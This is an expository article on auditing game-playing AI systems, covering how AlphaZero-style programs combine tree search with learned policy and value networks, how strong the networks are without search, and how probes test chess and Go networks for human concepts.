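# Auditing AI systems whose skill lies in learned judgement rather than explicit search

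## How game programs combine learned judgement with search

Auditing an AI system means examining it to find out what it can do, how it reaches its outputs and when it goes wrong. The difficulty depends on where the system's skill lies. Some programs work through their options one by one and record what they tried. Others use a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters training has adjusted over many examples. The network takes in a situation and returns a judgement at once, without recording steps that an auditor could check.

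Programs that play chess and Go combine search with learned judgement. The search tries out moves and replies, and a neural network judges the resulting positions. Researchers can switch off the search and study the network alone. They can also measure playing strength precisely, and in many chess positions they can establish the right move with certainty. This makes the two games well suited to research on auditing learned judgement.

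An auditor asks what knowledge such a program contains, why it chose a given move, and where it will fail. A program can win nearly all its games and still leave these questions open, because the results don't show how it achieved them.

Three programs recur in this research. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone and lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. With the network design described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), it has beaten newer versions of Stockfish in major computer tournaments. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a strong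 open-source Go program. According to the project's site, volunteers were still supporting its public training run in September 2026.

### Two outputs from one network

Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs evaluated positions with a formula that people had largely written by hand. The 2016 version of Stockfish added up weighted terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and other features, and combined this evaluation with a search of about 70 million positions a second. Anyone could print out the terms to see why Stockfish rated a position highly.

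AlphaZero has no such terms. Its network computes

(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position on the board, p is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, and v is a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that estimates how the game will end. The part that produces p goes by the name of policy network, and the part that produces v is the value network. In the first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, these really were two networks. DeepMind (2017) merged them in AlphaGo Zero, and in AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo they are two output "heads" on one shared body, though the old names have stuck.

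Leela's value head gives slightly more information than AlphaZero's, with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the win probability minus the loss probability, so a position with a 40 percent chance of a win, 30 percent of a draw and 30 percent of a loss has a value of 0.10. The network gives no reasons for these numbers, and for each move it returns only a probability, such as 0.02.

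### One step of the search

The network works within Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree from the current position, with possible continuations as its branches. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random moves that older programs played from a new position to the end of the game to evaluate it. AlphaZero and its successors evaluate new positions with the value network instead.

For every move in the tree, the program stores the prior (the probability from the policy network), how many times the search has gone through the move, and the average value of everything found below it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela updates these numbers. Each step starts at the root and follows the tree downwards, taking the move that scores highest under a fixed rule at each position (select). When the path reaches a position that is not yet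 in the tree, the program adds it (expand). The network then runs once on the new position and returns its value and priors for the available moves (evaluate). Finally, the program carries the value back along the path to the root and averages it into the record of each move, flipping the sign at every turn because one player's gain is the other's loss (back up). For checkmates and draws by rule, the program uses the exact score instead of running the network.

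Each such step counts as one visit, and the number of visits per decision is the usual measure of search effort. When the program reaches its search limit, it plays the most visited move. That move usually also has the best average value, but not always.

Everything turns on the selection rule. At each position the search follows the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far below the move, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The weight of the second term is set by c, which Wu set to 1.1 for KataGo and which grows slowly in Leela as visits accumulate. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second adds a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has visited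 little.

Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times, so that √N = 10. Two of the moves have the following figures.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.6 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.098 | ≈ 0.198 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.100 | 0.150 |

Move A scores higher, so the search chooses it over B, even though it has already examined A sixty times and B only once. The prior determines this choice. If the policy network had given B a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.02, B would have scored 0.20 and ranked above A.

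If both values stay the same and the search chooses no other move, it will visit A 43 more times before it visits B again. B's value of 0.05 is weak evidence, because after one visit it is only the value network's estimate of the position after B. If B is a sacrifice whose benefit appears three moves later, the search has not yet reached the position where it appears. Wu saw this happen in informal tests with KataGo. A good but unusual move would get a poor first evaluation, the search would visit other moves instead, and the move would stay undiscovered.

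More search weakens the hold of the prior. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus while √N raises the bonus of all the others, and so the scores of the moves draw together over time, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) illustrates. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the process is heading for. The shares of visits that the moves receive come close to the distribution y that maximises

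(average of Q under y) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c · √N / (A + N)

where A is the number of legal moves and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Put plainly, the search looks for high value and pays a penalty for departing from the policy network, and λ is the size of the penalty. With 30 legal moves and c = 1, λ is about 0.077 after 100 visits and about 0.010 after 10,000. The policy network's influence does fade, then, but it takes a hundred times the effort to cut its weight to roughly an eighth. At the other extreme, where all moves look equally good, Wu notes that visits simply fall in proportion to the priors.

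The value network also influences the search, and extra visits do not reduce its influence in the same way. Older chess programs take the best move for each side at every level of the tree, so the error from one badly misjudged position can reach the root. AlphaZero instead averages the network's evaluations, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors then tend to cancel out across a large branch. But if the network misjudges a whole type of position in the same way, those errors do not cancel, because every position of that type in the branch adds the same error to the average.

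Because it relies so heavily on the network, the program can play well while searching far fewer positions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and still won their match.

### Self-play, or how the search trains the network

The network starts with random parameters and is useless. It improves because the search, even with a poor network, usually finds somewhat better moves than the network would pick alone. The program plays against itself, running a search for every move, and keeps two things from each position: the share of visits that each move received, and the result of the game once it has ended. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

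(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

with a small added penalty on large parameters. In the first term z is the actual result (−1, 0 or +1) and v is what the value network predicted. The second term adds up over all moves, with π for a move's share of the visits and p for the probability from the policy network, and it is smallest when the two match. So the policy network learns to predict where a search would spend its visits, and the value network learns to predict who wins. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which yield better targets. AlphaZero went through 44 million games of chess in this way, at 800 search steps per move, in nine hours on several thousand specialised chips.

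Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) arrived at the same loop independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They describe it as a slow expert (the search) teaching a fast apprentice (the network) that then helps the expert. Their experiments measured the gain at each stage in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that used 10,000 steps per move. Without doing any search, the trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97 percent of games. Doubling the plain search's steps instead, which took about as much time as adding the network, raised its win rate to only 56 percent.

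They also compared training the network to copy the move the search finally chose with training it to copy the full spread of the search's visits. The two networks were about equally good at guessing the search's choice, but the one trained on visits was stronger by about 50 points of Elo, the rating scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. The spread of visits contains information about the runners-up, and a network that has learned it makes less serious mistakes.

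The worked example shows a weakness in the loop. If the search stops after its 100 visits, the training target is 0.60 for move A and 0.01 for move B. The policy network had given B 0.02, so training lowers B's probability further on the basis of one visit. Sandmann and colleagues make the general point that training can learn only from what the prior lets the search find. Grill and colleagues make a similar criticism about moves whose priors are so low that a search with a normal budget never visits them.

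Developers have known about this problem from the start and take measures against it. During self-play, AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo all mix random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search sometimes examines an unpromising move seriously. KataGo's mixture is 75% network prior and 25% noise. KataGo also guarantees a minimum of √(2 · P · N) visits to any root move that has had at least one. If move B's prior is 0.02 after the noise, its minimum is √(2 × 0.02 × 100) = 2. B has had one visit, so KataGo in training would examine it next after all. If the second visit gives no reason to prefer B, KataGo removes the extra visits before computing the training target, and B drops out of the target entirely.

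These measures apply to training games. In a real match Leela adds no noise, so the search neglects moves the policy network has learned to rate very low until the visit count grows large enough. Even in training, noise helps with a blind spot only if the right move happens to come up in self-play, in the right kind of position, and then scores well enough on its first evaluation to be searched further.

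The value network learns from even less, because each game supplies only one result. It must learn from millions of these results which features of a position lead to a win. Wu remarks that a loss does not show the network which part of the board was responsible. KataGo therefore also trains its network to predict who will own each point of the board at the end, which speeds up learning considerably. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) points out that these extra predictions are not used to choose moves.

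Leela's current networks show that self-play and training need not happen in one continuous loop. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the released network learned by ordinary supervised training on the visit counts and results recorded in a stored collection of self-play games. The searches in those games had taken place earlier, with other networks.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

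The two halves of the loop are examples of a distinction that applies well beyond games. Suppose that for each situation x, the task is to find the answer y that minimises some function f(y; x). Direct optimisation tries out and compares candidate answers for a particular x when it comes up. Amortised optimisation does the work in advance, by training a model on many situations drawn from some distribution until it can map a new x straight to a good y.

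The word "amortise" comes from accounting, where it means to spread out a cost. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the formal definition and an example from image modelling, in which a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of problems that took about 8 seconds to solve from scratch. Amos calls a model fully amortised if it never evaluates the objective function f again after training. The definitions concern continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, but the idea extends fairly easily to moves on a board.

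In chess, x is the position and y is the move. MCTS is direct optimisation, since it builds a tree for the current decision and uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads. The policy network is fully amortised, since it returns move probabilities in one pass without checking them. The value network amortises the judgement of positions. A complete engine is a hybrid, a direct search that relies on amortised judgement at every step. Self-play continually converts direct search into amortised judgement, because each search takes hundreds of network runs and training stores part of the result in the networks, where a single run can retrieve it.

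Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) carried out the same conversion in one step in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in some 530 million positions, which gave 15 billion evaluations and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the results. The largest network plays strong chess without any search. It cannot be playing from memory, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

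The quality of amortised optimisation depends on the situations in the training distribution, and Amos lists generalisation by such models among the hard open topics. Direct search has no comparable dependence, except through any amortised parts it uses. The definition of amortised optimisation specifies when the work takes place, but not what the network computes when it answers. A network with many layers could in principle run through a few moves and replies inside those layers, and an auditor who saw only the output could not tell.

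### What the three questions come to for a single move

Suppose the program played A when B was the winning move. The search tree partly explains why. A had sixty visits and B had one, because B's prior was 0.02 and its only evaluation was 0.05. Someone with the stored numbers could redo the arithmetic and confirm every selection the search made. But the tree doesn't explain why the prior was 0.02. The prior comes from a network whose parameters (about 95 million in the version of Leela that Sandmann and colleagues study) condense the outcomes of a very large number of earlier searches, and no record connects the prior to any of those searches.

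To establish what the system knows, an auditor therefore has to explain why the network produced the 0.02. The network may have detected the sacrifice and a flaw in it. It may have detected the sacrifice and no flaw, but rated the move low because similar sacrifices mostly lost in training. Or it may have no internal representation of a sacrifice. All three cases produce the same output here but would produce different outputs in other positions, so the auditor has to look inside the network or test it on more positions.

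The selection rule suggests two kinds of position where the program will fail. In the first, the right move has a low prior and the search budget runs out before the search gets back to it. A larger budget fixes this. In the second, the value network makes the same error throughout a branch, so the search can visit the branch thousands of times and average that error into an estimate that looks reliable.

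## What a search tree shows an auditor, and how strong a network is without one

A program that searches leaves a record of how it reached each move, in the form of a search tree. How much an auditor can learn from the tree depends on what it consists of and where the scores at the ends of its branches come from. The table compares four designs on the auditor's three questions.

| Design | What does it know? | Why this move? | Where will it fail? |
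|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a hand-written evaluation (Stockfish before August 2020) | Readable in the code | Traceable to named terms | Partly: a missing term is visible, its cost in play is not |
| Search over real positions with a learned evaluation (AlphaZero, Leela, KataGo, current Stockfish) | No answer | Traceable to the network's outputs | Partly: neglected moves are visible, misjudged positions are not |
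| Search over learned internal states (MuZero) | No answer | Traceable to outputs for states that may match no real position | Hardly at all |
| Network without search | No answer | Only a score or probability for each move | No answer |

The hand-written evaluation answers the most. Stockfish's developers gave it up all the same, because it played worse.

### Thirteen named terms against one network

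For about three years Stockfish contained both kinds of evaluation, so the two can be compared on the same position. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces the program's diagnostic output for a middlegame in which Black is a pawn up and has the move. Scores are in pawns, and positive scores favour White.

The hand-written evaluation lists thirteen terms, each with one value for the middlegame and one for the endgame. In the middlegame column, White gains 0.83 for mobility and 0.37 for space, but loses 0.79 for Black's passed pawns, 0.73 for material and 0.46 for threats. The program combines all the terms into a score of −1.00, which favours Black. Anyone who disagrees can point to the term that seems wrong, look up its code and change its weight.

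The network scores the same position at +1.54, so White stands better. Its output has only two parts, −0.57 for material and +2.12 for everything else. The diagnostic command also takes each piece off the board in turn and runs the network again. By this measure White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's queen 5.04. Black's pawn on h4 comes out at 1.17 in White's favour, as if Black would be better off without it, possibly because it blocks Black's own rook from attacking the white king. But with the pawn gone, White's king is in check while Black is to move. No legal game can reach such a position, so the network's training did not need to cover it, and the 1.17 may have little to do with the real position.

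The network entered Stockfish's development version on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that it is called an "efficiently updatable neural network" because a typical move changes only part of the calculation, which makes the network fast enough for a search that visits millions of positions. It was trained on the scores that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions, so it is also a case of amortised computation. It added about 90 Elo in the first large tests. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, followed on 2 September 2020, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

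Stockfish's developers stopped changing the old evaluation but kept it in the program, and by the end it was used only for positions that a large material difference had nearly decided. They had deleted it by 13 July 2023, the date of a clean-up recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023). The message attached to the deletion, Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, put the old code at roughly a quarter of the program and its remaining benefit at about 2 Elo. The project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, rates the program about 250 Elo weaker when the old evaluation fully replaces the network, which means an expected score of about 19 percent. The first official release without the old evaluation was version 16.1, in 2024. For version 19, released in 2026, Stockfish reports training on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had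 rescored, so its search now relies on a network that learned from another network.

### Real positions and imagined ones

Stockfish and Leela still have a great advantage for an auditor because every branch of their search trees is a sequence of legal moves. An auditor can play out a branch on a board, give the final position to a different engine and see whether the two evaluations agree. This is fairly simple with Stockfish, because a move's score comes from one position at the end of one line. Leela averages over perhaps thousands of positions, so no single one accounts for the score. With either engine, the check finds errors one position at a time but does not reveal what type of position the network misjudges. Such misjudgements have caused Go programs to lose to weak opponents despite heavy search.

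MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, removes even this check. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, whereas MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. It has three networks:

s₀ = h(board),  (r, s₁) = g(s₀, a),  (p, v) = f(s₁)

The network h turns the current board into a hidden state s₀, a block of numbers with no fixed meaning. The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and a move a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state s₁. The network f gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The tree search runs over these hidden states. Training corrects errors in the predicted rewards, values and visit shares, but it doesn't require s₁ to resemble the board after move a. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero,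 says the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

To read such a tree, someone has to translate the hidden states back into boards. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to do this alongside MuZero, on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. With the finished program, the decoded boards had stones in the right places for the kinds of positions it normally reaches. The stones were blurred and misplaced for positions from early in training, when the program still played badly, and for positions the dynamics network predicted 20 moves ahead. In the Atari games, the decoded images followed the real game for about five steps, which is as far ahead as MuZero was trained to predict.

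One decoded tree from MuZero's Gomoku search included stones placed on occupied points and moves played after Black had already won. In one branch White later completed a row of five too, and the predicted result did not change. These errors did little harm to MuZero's play, because its values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. But they would mislead an auditor who read the tree as a list of the continuations MuZero had considered.

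Guei and colleagues also explain how the program can play well with a faulty model. In Go, the program overvalued some imagined positions and undervalued others, so an average over 15 or 30 successive positions had a smaller error than a single value. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where the learned model was worse, scores fell once the search ran to thousands of steps.

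In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on Breakout and two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They compared the rewards that the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that the real environment gave. The error grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own usual behaviour, and also grew as the sequence became less likely under the agent's policy.

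In a further test, He and colleagues gave all actions equal priors, so that the learned model alone guided the search, and replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model. This search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. When they restored the policy prior, planning beat the policy alone in the two control tasks but not in Breakout. They infer that the prior not only saves time but also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

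An auditor who asks why a program did not play some other move is asking about a move that the policy rates low. AlphaZero's tree has few visits to such a move but shows the true position after it, whereas the position in MuZero's tree may be wrong. It is less clear how far this holds for full-size chess and Go agents, because He and colleagues did not test board games, and Guei and colleagues found the learned model more robust in board games than in Atari.

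### How much of the skill is in the network

Switching the search off shows how much it contributes. The network can then play in two usual ways. A policy player runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. A value player runs the network on the position after every legal move and plays the move whose resulting position scores best, which takes about 20 to 30 runs and amounts to looking one move ahead. Researchers call both searchless.

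Ruoss and colleagues entered both kinds of player in a tournament with the full programs, limited to 400 search steps per move.

| Program | Policy player | Value player | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2020 version) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela (2024 convolutional network) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search made AlphaZero 693 Elo points stronger than its policy player, and Leela 566 points stronger. With a 566-point lead, Leela with search would score about 96 percent against its own policy. Larger search budgets widen the gap. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network rose from 1658 Elo as a policy player to 3251 with 100,000 search steps per move, although the last tenfold increase in steps added only 137 points. So an audit of the network alone examines a much weaker player than the one people use, but all the judgement in the stronger player comes from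 that network.

Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformer reached a rating of 2299 in the same tournament, about level with Leela's policy. Its training positions came from 10 million games people played on the chess site Lichess in February 2023, and Stockfish 16 evaluated each legal move for 50 milliseconds. The program plays the move for which the network predicts the best winning chances. Ratings rose with network size, from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million.

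The largest version also played blitz, games of a few minutes per side, on Lichess. It earned a rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans and 2299 over 228 games that were nearly all against other programs. These games involved some search, because Stockfish chose among the program's five best moves when all five had predicted winning chances above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

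In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained the Leela team's own transformer, with 243 million parameters, on 500 million self-play games. It rated 2347 as a policy player and 2385 as a value player, on a scale that sets the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. The policy player needed about a thirtieth of that network's computation per move. Much of the gain came from giving the network information about how squares relate on a chessboard, where a bishop can travel between opposite corners in one move.

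This network also evaluated some positions more accurately than a deep search did. In one game against Stockfish, Leela had a lost position but built a fortress, a defensive set-up the opponent cannot break. The network on its own gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3 percent. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated White as 7 pawns ahead. More than a hundred moves later, its evaluation still had White ahead by more than 3 pawns.

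In another game, the network favoured a pawn move that trapped White's rook, giving the move a probability of 37 percent. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that made the trap work, the probability fell to 4.76 percent. Unlike the Stockfish command that removes each piece in turn, this edit tests one specific explanation. The result is decent evidence that the network favoured the move because of the trap.

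The highest searchless rating on this scale is now 2466 ± 36, which Monroe and colleagues measured for the value player of their 191-million-parameter Leela network. The policy player of the same network rated 2374 ± 37. *Beyond Search-Imitation* then trained that policy further by self-play without search and gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points. This was the best result among many configurations, so part of the gain is probably luck.

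### What play without search still gets wrong

Forced checkmates give the cleanest measure of what a network lacks without search, because the right answer is certain and the length of the required calculation is known. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested the policy of the same Leela network and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate.

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
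|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (%) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

A simple program that tries every move would solve all of these mates, given enough time. The network almost never misses a mate in one, but it misses more than 40 percent of the mates in five. The extra self-play training raised the share of mates in four that it solves to about 81 percent.

The same experiments show that such puzzles are a risky test of general strength. A copy of the network trained only on puzzles improved its accuracy on a mixed set from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, the largest gain in the study. But it also became about 258 Elo weaker and lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

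Strong players who reviewed the games of Ruoss and colleagues' network found that it attacked enterprisingly and often gave up material for long-term gains. When it lost to other programs, they usually traced the loss to a single tactical mistake, such as capturing with a bishop and then losing it to a simple pawn advance.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The Stockfish scores used to train it gave every forced mate a 100 percent chance of winning, so they did not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. A search would show which mate is shorter. The network's input also leaves out the earlier moves of the game, so it can start on one winning plan, switch to another and let the game drift towards a draw. For the same reason, it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The program around the network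 had to check for that separately.

Unfamiliar positions weaken the network more than any of this. Fischer random chess keeps the rules of movement but shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces. The 9-million-parameter network had a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in this variant, playing mainly against other programs in both. Ruoss and colleagues did not test the larger networks on the variant, so how much a larger size would help is unknown.

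### Why the rating depends on the opponents

The ratings of 2895 against humans and 2299 against programs belong to the same network. If both numbers lay on one scale, the network would have an expected score of 97 percent against itself. They don't, because the Elo formula uses only differences. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

and adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change none of the predictions. Two groups of players who rarely meet can therefore drift apart, and on Lichess humans rarely play against programs.

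Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further causes. Humans tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on, which gives the network a chance to spoil its win. Programs also exploit tactical mistakes that a human in a blitz game may miss. Both causes involve real weaknesses in the network that games against humans hide. Nobody has measured how much of the gap each cause explains.

A network's rating also depends on which engines it plays. When *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three networks of Ruoss and colleagues against Stockfish, the smallest got a rating of 2403 instead of 2025, and the middle one, at 2584, overtook the largest, at 2505. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) takes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from an April 2026 engine rating list. For the same reason, it makes no sense to subtract a searchless network's rating from either figure.

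The evidence for the label "grandmaster-level" is even weaker. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies it to Leela's policy network, and its evidence is puzzle scores and a 5–0 result against one human rated above 2100. A player rated 2300, well short of the 2500 that the grandmaster title requires, would win five games in a row against a 2100 opponent about a quarter of the time if no games were drawn. *Beyond Search-Imitation*, which works with the same network, uses "master" instead and notes that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, where human opponents have hours to look for the network's blunders.

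## Testing chess and Go networks for human concepts

Unlike Stockfish's old evaluation, a game network has no named terms for king safety or material, but its inner layers may still compute something equivalent. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). If the probe works on new positions, the activations contain information about the concept in a form that a simple model can extract, but the network may not use that information to choose a move.

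### How a probe works

The main study of this kind in chess is *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. "Has the bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. King safety is a score that a chess engine's code computes. Because a program supplies these numbers, nobody has to label positions by hand.

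The next step is to run the network on many positions and store its activations. AlphaZero's network passes the board through 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes 16,384. Let zₙ be the output of one block for position n, and cₙ the value of the concept in that position. The probe's prediction is w · zₙ + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Training leaves the network alone and looks for the w and b that minimise

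(1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

For yes-or-no concepts, an extra function squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1.

The first part of the formula is the average squared error over N positions. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and because it uses absolute values, it drives most weights to exactly zero. The resulting sparse probe reads only a small share of the activations. With 16,384 weights and at most 100,000 training positions, a probe without a penalty could fit chance patterns in the sample. In the longer preprint, McGrath and colleagues (2021) report trying λ values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for numerical concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts. They chose the value separately for each probe, using held-out positions.

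*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives another reason to penalize large probe weights. In any finite sample, even directions in the activations that don't affect the network's output will correlate slightly with the concept by chance, and probes without a penalty tend to pick them up. Probes with a penalty on squared weights were close to the directions that a different method finds by testing which changes affect the output.

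The probe then has to predict the concept in 30,000 further positions. For numerical concepts the score is

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − prediction)² / Σ (cₙ − average)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts it is twice the accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 90 percent scores 0.8.

A high probe score means little without something to compare it with, because the board already determines nearly all of these concepts. The network can only rearrange the information in its input until a weighted sum is enough to extract a concept such as king safety. The probe has to be simple because a sufficiently powerful one could work out king safety from the raw board, and its success would reveal nothing about the network.

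McGrath and colleagues therefore compare each score with three baselines. A probe on the raw input shows how much a weighted sum can get directly from the board. A probe on a network with random parameters shows how much comes merely from spreading the board over more numbers, since each block outputs 16,384 and the input has 7,616. A probe trained to predict random labels scored zero, as it should, in every block and at every stage of training, so the real scores don't come from a probe that can fit anything.

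### What AlphaZero's network encodes, and when it learned it

McGrath and colleagues used 209 concepts. Of these, 93 came from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation terms they split by side and by phase of the game. They programmed the other 116 themselves, including forks, pins, open files and many features of pawn structure. The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. AlphaZero trained for a million steps, with a copy of its network saved every 1,000 steps. The researchers probed every block in many of these copies.

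They drew a "what-when-where plot" for each concept, with the block on one axis, the training step on another and the probe's score as the height. In a typical plot, the score is low for the input and for the untrained network, and stays low until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, the score rises quickly with depth over the first ten blocks or so, then levels off. A second training run gave similar plots.

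| Concept | How well the probes read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 steps on |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | High accuracy, still rising in the last blocks |
| Stockfish 8's threats term | Fairly low, with a peak in an early block and then a sharp fall |
| Stockfish 8's material term | Falls in the later blocks after about 100,000 steps |
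| Each side's piece count | Trivial, even from the raw input |
| Own pawns on the same colour as one's bishop | Low even at its best |

The fall in the later blocks may occur because the network uses the information for further computation and then discards it, or because it keeps the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Either way, an auditor who looked only at the last layer would have missed the information.

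A low score is hard to interpret, partly because of the sparsity penalty. If a network has one activation per square showing whether the opponent's queen can be captured there, the information is complete, but a sparse probe may use only the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest. McGrath and colleagues suspect a similar effect for pawn concepts, which scored worst, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear probe recovers.

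Some of the probe's errors may also come from the label. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, the team found 12 in which it rated White higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out before it calls the evaluation function, so the function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does need to. If this explanation is right, the probe's worst errors come from the label, and the network judges those positions better. It would also make little sense to hope for an r² of 1. Stockfish's king safety term is one programmer's formula for a concept that grandmasters disagree about, and a network with a better concept of king safety would score lower on it. Sandmann and colleagues use the same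 Stockfish 8 terms for Leela, so their results are comparable but have the same weakness.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value network's output from six Stockfish terms. Material was among the first to matter, at about 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility counted for little until about 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled near the textbook values, such as a rook being worth about five pawns, after 128,000 steps.

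Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, reviewed games between successive versions of the network before he had seen the other results. He found that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions and lost because of it. The version from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material but underestimated attacks on its king, and the version from 128,000 steps was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. This is one expert's reading, but it is based on games rather than probes, and it agrees with the regression on the order of learning.

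Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he picked ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the team had the versions play 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the network gained 365 Elo in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences fit Kramnik's impression, but they are small for ten openings a set, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

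The concepts a network has learned probably don't determine which move it prefers, which limits what an auditor can do with a list of them. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, and experts consider them about equally good. Two of four training runs produced networks that gave one reply a probability of more than 85 percent, and the other two produced networks that gave the other reply about 90 percent. Yet the concept plots hardly differed between the two runs the team compared.

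### Go: labels from players' comments

Go players use many terms that are very hard to define in code, such as *sente*, which roughly means having the initiative. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from written comments instead. Volunteers on a teaching site had reviewed 9,524 full-size games move by move and left 458,182 comments. For each of 30 common Go terms, the researchers trained a probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained that term. They did this for a network trained to imitate human moves and for ELF OpenGo, a program similar to AlphaGo Zero.

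The researchers scored each probe by how often it rates a position whose comment contains the word higher than one whose comment doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For ELF OpenGo, "pincer" (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) scored 0.91, "ko" (a repetitive capture) 0.86, "atari" (a threat to capture) 0.73 and "up" 0.58. They also wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board itself, including ladders and walls. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.98, compared with 0.70 for the words.

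Most of this gap comes from the comments. Reviewers rarely point out an atari that both players can see, and they often mention things that did not happen in the game. The 0.73 for "atari" therefore depends on the reviewers' habits as well as on the network, and it does not show that the network is poor at detecting threats to capture.

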